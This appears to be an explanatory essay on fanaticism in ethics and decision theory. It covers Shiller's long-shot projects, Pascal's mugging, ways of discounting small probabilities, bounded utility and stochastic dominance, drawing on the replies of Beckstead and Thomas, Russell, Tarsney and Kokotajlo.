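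Another commenter thought it implausible that fanaticism would lead back to familiar causes. They argued that a fanatic doesn't care whether the future is full of happy people, and should fund a stable totalitarian hellscape if that had a slightly better chance of producing infinite value. The best plan might be to do absurdist research on the largest possible scale, by building a fanatical AI instead of an aligned one and filling the universe with computers that search for ways to produce infinite value. The reply was that one of the likelier routes to infinite value is a God who rewards people for helping one another, so a fanatic should mostly do conventional good, though this conclusion depends on the guess about God.

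### Larger infinities

Michael St. Jules proposed trying to influence whether our descendants pursue larger infinities of value, an option between ordinary work on human survival and absurdist research. Mathematicians distinguish infinities of different sizes, called cardinals. For instance, there are infinitely many whole numbers, but there are more points on a line. The values that guide the future may become fixed when people develop artificial general intelligence or colonise space, and St. Jules expected that by default few resources would go to pursuing larger infinities. A fanatic concerned mainly with suffering would try to prevent such infinities instead.

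Shiller guessed that doubling the resources our descendants devote to the search would be about as good as halving the risk of extinction, and easier because almost nobody works on increasing those resources. If the chance of success is proportional to the resources, doubling them is better than halving the risk whenever the risk is below two-thirds. With a 10% risk, for example, halving it raises the chance of survival only from 90% to 95%, while doubling the resources doubles the chance of success.

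Shiller liked the approach, but asked whether there was any plausible way to produce such amounts of value on the standard picture of the world. St. Jules thought it might be possible if space, time and quantum branching are continuous and one counts people separately in each branch. He had no particular ideas for producing anything larger, and mainly hoped that people in the future would discover a way.

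St. Jules also warned that a fanatic who adds up all the value in the universe before comparing two actions might have to be indifferent to everything, since both totals may be infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, find that many theories people use to argue for improving the far future face this problem. Ord's numbers allow one infinite total to be larger than another, because ω + 1 is greater than ω. But he needs a central point from which to start adding up value spread through infinite space, and physics doesn't supply one.

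### Long shots without limit

Pascal's mugging is a version of Pascal's wager in which a mugger makes the offer. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* lists a 2007 post by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and a 2009 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will keep his word. The wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected return is 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so he should hand over the wallet.

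A reply in *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* suggests that someone who maximises expected value could avoid Pascal's mugging with a better rule for dealing with strategic opponents, but it doesn't propose one. The reply concedes that the wager follows fairly straightforwardly from fanaticism. A rule about opponents wouldn't help with Shiller's projects either, because nobody is trying to trick the fanatic into creating branches.

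One commenter on Shiller's post objected that long shots are too easy to invent. If you take one mugger seriously, anyone can mug you. You also have to consider that a shy god may be waiting for your prayer, or that the world will become a paradise if you say a certain string of characters in the next few seconds, so whatever you do, you may be passing up something infinitely better.

Shiller agreed that Pascal's wager is "somewhat fraught", but thought that branching was different. He argued that nobody invented the many-worlds interpretation to support a conclusion about charity, that there is some evidence for something like it, and that it is hard to think of an equally plausible theory on which the same actions would prevent branching. The commenter replied that anyone who acts on many-worlds should also act on every other theory with similar odds, such as the idea that we live in a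 simulation, and might end up following somebody's motivated reasoning.

Shiller responds well to theories that simply reverse an action's effect, but gives less reason to think that branching would beat all its competitors. For any hypothesis on which you can multiply value by 2^1000, someone can describe another on which you can multiply it by 2^2000. Unless the probabilities fall as fast as the payoffs rise, there will always be a better long shot, so none will be the best.

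### Correcting the estimates

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* proposes making the probabilities fall that fast. Before looking at any evidence, you assume that the chance of having an effect of size N is at most proportional to 1/N. If the mugger promises a thousand times more, you become a thousand times more doubtful, and the expected value stays the same. You give infinite effects zero probability. Voting can still make sense, because a vote in a close election has roughly one chance in N of changing the result for N people. You could also accept a long shot if you had good evidence for its probability. But for a thousand branchings, this assumption would require a probability of about 10^-301, far below Shiller's 10^-18.

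The obvious objection is that this is motivated reasoning, since you are choosing your beliefs to avoid an unwelcome decision. Shiller replies that people do something similar with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times. If you began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, you would still give the next toss a 50% chance of landing heads. To learn from experience, you have to assume from the start that some patterns are more likely than others.

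Shiller answered that many assumptions would allow people to learn. For example, you could favour simple hypotheses in every case but one, and some complicated hypothesis in that one. If usefulness is the only argument for Occam's razor, we have little reason to prefer the razor to such slight variations. He admitted that he had no better justification. As for the mugger, he suggested accepting that it is rational to hand over the wallet and being thankful that we aren't rational.

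Another commenter on Shiller's post suggested shrinking expected value estimates towards a prior, which is what you believed before the calculation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has defended a version of this. Your prior, based on experience, might be that the values of your actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a calculation then gives a value of X with a standard error of s, the corrected estimate is X/(1 + s²), so an estimate of a million with a standard error of a million shrinks to about one-millionth.

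But the bell curve almost rules out extreme successes, giving an action 40 standard deviations above the mean less than one chance in 10^300. A person's everyday decisions can hardly justify so much confidence about sorcerers or the structure of the universe. *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* points out that, with a less extreme prior, the mugger can raise the offer until it outweighs your doubts. It also suggests that people usually decide that paying would be ridiculous and then look for a calculation to support that decision.

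Shiller thought that shrinking estimates toward a prior made sense for GiveWell, where one can treat a calculation as an experiment with a margin of error, but he didn't think his projects were like that. He thought the prior should be your estimate after thinking through all the issues, perhaps just before you put in exact numbers. At that point, he thought, you could reasonably give a fanatical project an extremely high expected value, or at least be radically uncertain about it. A fixed discount doesn't help much either, because a few more splits make up for it.

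The last proposal was to cap the influence of extremely large and small numbers. Shiller said this fit his own conclusions, but that expected value calculations contain no such cap, and he asked how the commenter would defend one. A fanatic can't adopt such a cap, because if it were strict enough, no prize could make up for a tiny probability.

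## Why Shiller calls fanaticism rational but unreasonable

Shiller was largely inclined to agree with fanaticism as a claim about rationality. When a commenter asked what kind of objection he was making, he asked readers not to take the post as a reductio, an argument that refutes a view by showing that it leads to absurdity. He rejected only the step from what is rational to how people should act. He didn't want far-fetched possibilities to draw attention away from animal welfare or global poverty, even if it would be rational to let them.

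The post therefore uses two standards. A rational decision procedure, as Shiller understands it, is complete and consistent, meaning that it covers every possible wager and makes no arbitrary distinctions. It would be arbitrary, for example, to refuse to pay a penny for a wager but give up your life savings for the same wager with a 0.0000000000001% higher probability of winning. Shiller thinks that anyone who isn't a fanatic will end up making distinctions like this if they face enough wagers. A reasonable person can accept such distinctions. Shiller says the reasonable choice is to draw an arbitrary line between two remote wagers that nobody will ever offer you rather than spend your life preaching a religion you think is almost certainly false.

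He adds that rationality can be unfortunate in other cases, such as Newcomb's paradox. A very reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if they expect you to leave behind the $1,000 in an open one. Many philosophers think it is rational to take both boxes, although people who do so usually end up poorer. Shiller goes further with fanaticism, because he criticises the fanatic's choice and doesn't just call it unlucky.

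### What makes a choice reasonable

Shiller gives no general account of reasonableness. He describes the three projects and says it is pretty clear that doing them would be unreasonable. This leaves him open to Wilkinson's warning that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment Wilkinson cites, people were unwilling to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and they presumably thought this was reasonable. Shiller needs some basis for saying that they were wrong but that a person who ignores a one-in-a-trillion chance is not.

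His remark about wagers that nobody will offer suggests an answer. People face 1% risks all the time, so a habit of ignoring them soon does harm. Drawing an arbitrary line between two remote wagers does no harm until somebody offers you both, whereas missionary work would mean giving up your career. But this argument is about which way of deciding works better for people with limited time, and it could equally be an argument about rationality. One commenter expected rationality and reasonableness to converge for this sort of reason. They thought the best theory of rationality would explain why people with limited abilities who need to cooperate should be reasonable. If so, Shiller is wrong to assume that a rational procedure must cover every conceivable wager.

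### Whether rationality requires fanaticism

Shiller also concedes more to the fanatic than his sources do. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, but they don't recommend recklessness. They argue that it conflicts with principles at least as attractive as those that timid theories violate.

Beckstead and Thomas's main example is the St Petersburg game. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and win 2 units of value if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A person who maximises expected value would rather play than have any prize the game can pay. Suppose there are two independent games, A and B. Whatever B pays, this person would swap the winnings for a ticket to A, even though A is no better than B. This violates a principle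 they call prospect-outcome dominance, which says that if one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it is the better gamble.

Giving up expected value theory doesn't solve the problem. If you are reckless, then for any payoff, a half chance of some bigger payoff is better than getting the first for sure. A quarter chance of some third payoff is better than getting the second for sure, and so on without end. A gamble that offers a half chance of the second payoff, a quarter chance of the third, and so on is better than any of its possible outcomes. To avoid this, you would have to deny that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens. The timid theories that Beckstead and Thomas examine don't have this problem.

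Shiller can't defend fanatics by replying that nobody can run a St Petersburg game, because he calls non-fanatics irrational for what they would do if somebody offered them enough wagers. If purely hypothetical wagers count, both fanatics and non-fanatics are irrational.

Beckstead and Thomas also describe a case that looks like absurdist research carried to its conclusion. People in the distant future have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They can spend their resources on an extremely good but finite utopia or on searching for a way to achieve infinite value. A reckless society would probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue even as it became more certain of failure.

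Russell finds problems for both fanatics and non-fanatics. One common complaint against non-fanatics is that their choices depend on what happens in distant galaxies they can't affect. But Russell shows that people who care only about the total number of happy lives can't fully avoid this if they accept stochastic dominance. His proof uses a St Petersburg lottery W, which creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, and two slightly worse lotteries, X and Y, which each create 1, 3, 7 or more with the same odds. W is clearly better than either X or Y. If distant galaxies made no difference, W here and another W far away would have to be better than X here and Y far away.

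Russell then links the lotteries with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. X and Y still have the right odds, but together they always create twice as many lives as W. So the supposedly better pair and the supposedly worse pair always have the same result.

Russell still regards fanaticism as a consistent option but thinks it has lost much of the elegance that made it attractive. He concludes that, among the alternatives, "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange", and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them.

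Completeness is doubtful too. Tarsney (2023) is inclined to reject it in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. He points out that we can deny that people must prefer the long shot without saying that they must prefer the sure thing. A person might have no settled preference between the two and be free to choose either, so they could turn down long shots for as long as consistency with their earlier choices allowed. Tarsney says this might be unreasonable, but "it is not obviously irrational". This is almost the reverse of Shiller's verdict, because here it is the extreme non-fanatic who may be rational but unreasonable.

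The debate was still going when Tarsney's paper appeared in a journal in 2025. Tarsney has also written a paper with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, so the middle position has opponents too. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites Wilkinson for contradictions that follow from giving up risk-neutral expected utility and a 2025 work by Kosonen for contradictions that follow from keeping it. Shiller's claim that only the fanatic is rational was contestable in 2022 and is no easier to defend now.

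### Ignoring one chance in a trillion

Shiller's practical advice is to ignore at least some probabilities of around one in a trillion, however valuable the possible outcome. The simple many-worlds theory and evangelical religions might be that probable, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to devote all of effective altruism's resources to either, and infers that some probabilities of that size shouldn't count. This doesn't quite follow, because you could count the probability in full and still refuse to devote everything to either one if there is a limit to how good the outcome can be. Shiller sees no obvious cutoff, and though he would probably not ignore one chance in a thousand, he is unsure about one in a million or one in a billion.

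It doesn't follow that people should ignore every one-in-a-trillion chance, and Shiller wants a good explanation of why some count and others don't. He considers ignoring probabilities that are tiny because they depend on absurd metaphysical assumptions, while counting those that are tiny because many ordinary things would all have to go right. But he worries that this distinction is just a face-saving excuse for people who don't want to evangelise.

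Shiller finds it more promising to ask whether people face a kind of decision repeatedly, with independent outcomes. Suppose an activity carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. If people do it a million times and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63%, so ignoring the risk each time would be a bad policy. Now suppose a million people each pay for some quantum branching, and the theory behind it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. The chance that any of them achieves anything is still at most one in a trillion, because their success all depends on the same theory.

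A commenter compared ignoring small probabilities to being very thirsty and turning down a microlitre of water a million times, which adds up to a litre. The commenter added that a political party would soon go wrong if it gave every vote zero value because one vote hardly ever decides an election. The voting example suggests that whether small chances can add up to a large one matters more than whether they are independent. Votes in the same election all contribute to one result, but ignoring them would still be a mistake because their small chances can add up. Payments for branching can't add up to a large chance in this way, because their combined chance of success is never higher than the probability that the theory is true.

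This would give Shiller a better reason to treat metaphysical long shots differently, because every attempt to exploit a metaphysical theory depends on the same assumption. It wouldn't rule out absurdist research so easily, because if researchers found a million unrelated hypotheses, each with an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be about one in a million.

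The same point affects an argument by Bradley Monton, who defends ignoring small probabilities. People often justify maximising expected value by saying that gains and losses even out in the long run. Monton replies that we live only once, and not long enough for most long shots to pay off. Wilkinson thinks this has some force when your own life is at stake, but less in ethics, because the state of the world depends on the choices of very many people. If they all take long shots, some will succeed. Zhao similarly argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want us to maximise expected value consistently over a long series of choices. But long shots even out only if they don't all fail together, as they would if a billion people tried to save souls by preaching the same false religion.

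### Ways of discounting small probabilities

Monton calls his approach Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The simplest version ignores every outcome whose probability is below a set threshold. Beckstead and Thomas consider this fatally flawed, because the result depends on how finely you describe the outcomes. For example, a one-half chance of ten happy years is far above any sensible threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and if you list them separately, you ignore them all.

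Yoaav Isaacs objected that ignoring small probabilities clashes with dominance reasoning. Suppose two options have the same result unless some very unlikely event happens, in which case one of them saves a thousand lives. That option is plainly better, but someone who ignores the event will be indifferent between the two. Monton can add a rule that dominance breaks ties. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that this doesn't help when one option almost dominates the other. If the life-saving option also costs you a penny in some other very unlikely event, it no longer dominates, and someone who ignores both events will again be indifferent.

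Petra Kosonen has examined several more careful versions, including tail discounting. Beckstead and Thomas describe a form in which you rank each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, set aside a small share at each end, and compare the expected value of the rest, using the ends only to break ties. This method doesn't depend on how finely you divide the outcomes, and it respects dominance.

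Tail discounting could suit Shiller well, because it separates his three projects from more ordinary work on humanity's survival. Vast value from quantum branching is at the extreme upper end of what could happen, with a probability of perhaps one in a quintillion, so tail discounting ignores it. A small reduction in a 50% risk of human extinction still counts, because both survival and extinction are far too likely to be in the tails. Tarsney regards this as a weakness, since people who dislike fanaticism may also object to giving up a large, certain benefit for a minute change in such a risk.

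However, the threshold is still arbitrary. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which the chance of creating 10^80 lives is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold. Under tail discounting, that chance is no better than a chance of creating a single life that is two trillionths of a percent higher. Raising or lowering the threshold doesn't remove the problem. If you ignore chances below 0.00001, you may still have to give up any sure good for some prize with a probability of 0.000011.

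A stricter rule would ignore every sufficiently small change in probability, including changes to a 50% risk. Tarsney proves that such a rule gives people circular preferences. Suppose somebody will draw one of a million tickets, and you will get 1,000,001 good years whichever it is. You can trade this for 1,000,002 years, except that you get only one year if ticket 1 comes up. If you ignore one-in-a-million changes, you accept. The next trade adds a year to every result, except that ticket 2 now gives you only two years, the same as ticket 1. After a million trades like this, you get exactly a million years whichever ticket comes up, which is one year fewer than you started with, so you would prefer to go back to the start.

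Someone who ignored only differences smaller than one in a quadrillion would need at least a quadrillion trades to get back to where they started. Tarsney allows that such a person would be fairly hard to exploit, but still thinks it is a serious drawback to prefer each trade to the one before it and yet prefer the first to the final one. Shiller would presumably reply that nobody will offer that many trades.

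### Bounded utility and the drowning child

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written a series of posts on tiny probabilities, thought Shiller was too quick to dismiss a ceiling on value. He proposed a scale on which the best possible world scores 1 and the worst scores −1. On this scale, more happy lives are always good, but a few more matter much less if there are already a googolplex of them (10 to the power of 10^100). He admitted that this was awkward in some cases, especially those involving suffering, but thought an unlimited scale was worse. He also doubted that people who claimed to use an unlimited scale meant it, since nobody he knew was seriously starting to do absurdist research.

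Shiller answered with a thought experiment. You are walking home from an astronomy lecture about the enormous size of the universe when you see a child drowning in a pond and a life preserver within easy reach. There are so many people on other planets that the universe must be very near the maximum value, so the child's death makes almost no difference. But there is also a tiny chance that solipsism is true and yours is the only mind, in which case the universe is nowhere near the maximum and your comfort matters much more. Throwing the life preserver would be mildly unpleasant, so the altruistic thing to do is to let the child drown. Shiller found this conclusion much worse than the claim that fanaticism is unreasonable.

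Kokotajlo doubted that the calculation would favour letting the child drown. A universe is close to the maximum only if it is nearly perfect as well as very large, and ours contains a great deal of suffering and injustice. If you save the child, people like you in similar situations elsewhere will also save children, so your choice affects a small but not negligible part of everything that happens. The best possible world with one mind would also be vastly worse than the best possible large world. If the full calculation still favoured letting the child drown, he agreed that this would be a reductio, though he might then keep the ceiling and add a rule against such unvirtuous acts.

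Shiller replied that a ceiling on value would block his projects only if the universe were already near it. A simple calculation supports him. If saving one life raises the world's score by 10^-20, and quantum branching has one chance in 10^18 of raising it by 0.5, then quantum branching has an expected gain of 5 × 10^-19, which is fifty times as much. Saving the life would be better only if it raised the score by more or the world had less room to improve. But if the world had little room to improve, saving a life would also barely raise its score.

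Shiller also thought that giving acceptable advice was a dubious reason to choose a scale of value. He said that if expected value leads to bad decisions, you should change the decision rule, not your values. Another commenter suggested applying the limit to the difference an action makes, so that distant planets no longer affect the answer. Shiller changed the story so that each of two buttons would create the same large number of very good lives. The farther button would also throw the child a life preserver, but you would have to strain to reach it. The new lives bring either choice close to the limit, so saving the child again adds almost nothing, and the slight chance of solipsism again makes your comfort decisive. The commenter agreed that this was too egoistic. They suggested limiting the difference between the two options instead, but suspected that the resulting rankings wouldn't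 be transitive.

Even people who prefer a bounded scale may struggle to avoid fanaticism if they are unsure which moral theory is right. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who handles this uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and who always prefers an option if some theory they take seriously favours it and none opposes it. The person's utility must then be a weighted sum of the utilities in each theory. If even one of those is unbounded, so is the sum, however little credence the theory has. Shiller is largely inclined to agree that fanaticism is rational, so he must give such a theory some credence. One way to avoid this result is to follow only the theory you find most probable.

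### Rules that leave long shots optional

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, avoids both a ceiling and a threshold. He proposes that people should reject an option only if another one stochastically dominates it. Uncertainty about how much value the rest of the universe contains makes this seemingly weak rule stronger, as it did in Wilkinson's example about the Indus Valley. With enough of this uncertainty, many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value dominate the safer choice.

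Extreme long shots are much less likely to do so. Compare one life saved for certain with a probability p of V lives, and let B be the unknown number of lives elsewhere. To dominate, the gamble must be at least as likely as the sure thing to reach every total, so the following must hold for every whole number x:

p × P(x − V < B ≤ x) ≥ P(B = x)

The left side can never be greater than p, so the gamble fails to dominate if any single value of B has a probability above p, however large the prize is. For the gamble to dominate when p is 10^-18, your uncertainty about the universe would have to be so spread out that no exact number of lives had a probability above one in a quintillion. Fanatics usually respond to a low probability in the branching project by adding more splits to make the prize bigger, but here a bigger prize eventually stops helping.

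But this approach doesn't fully support Shiller either. One comment on *Layman's summary of resolving Pascallian decision problems* noted that when a gamble is extreme enough, neither option dominates and both are permissible. Russell calls this a half-hearted rejection of fanaticism, because the long shot is no worse than the safe choice. An effective altruist could either become a missionary or decline to without being irrational. Shiller would still need his other standard to call the missionary unreasonable.

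By 2024 Eric Schwitzgebel, whose sunglasses inspired the branching project, was treating formal decision theory as an optional tool. If he is right, people can stop using it where it gives bad advice without having to call themselves irrational. They still have to decide when to stop. Shiller would ignore some chances of one in a trillion, while Schwitzgebel's cutoff is far lower, at around one in 10^30.
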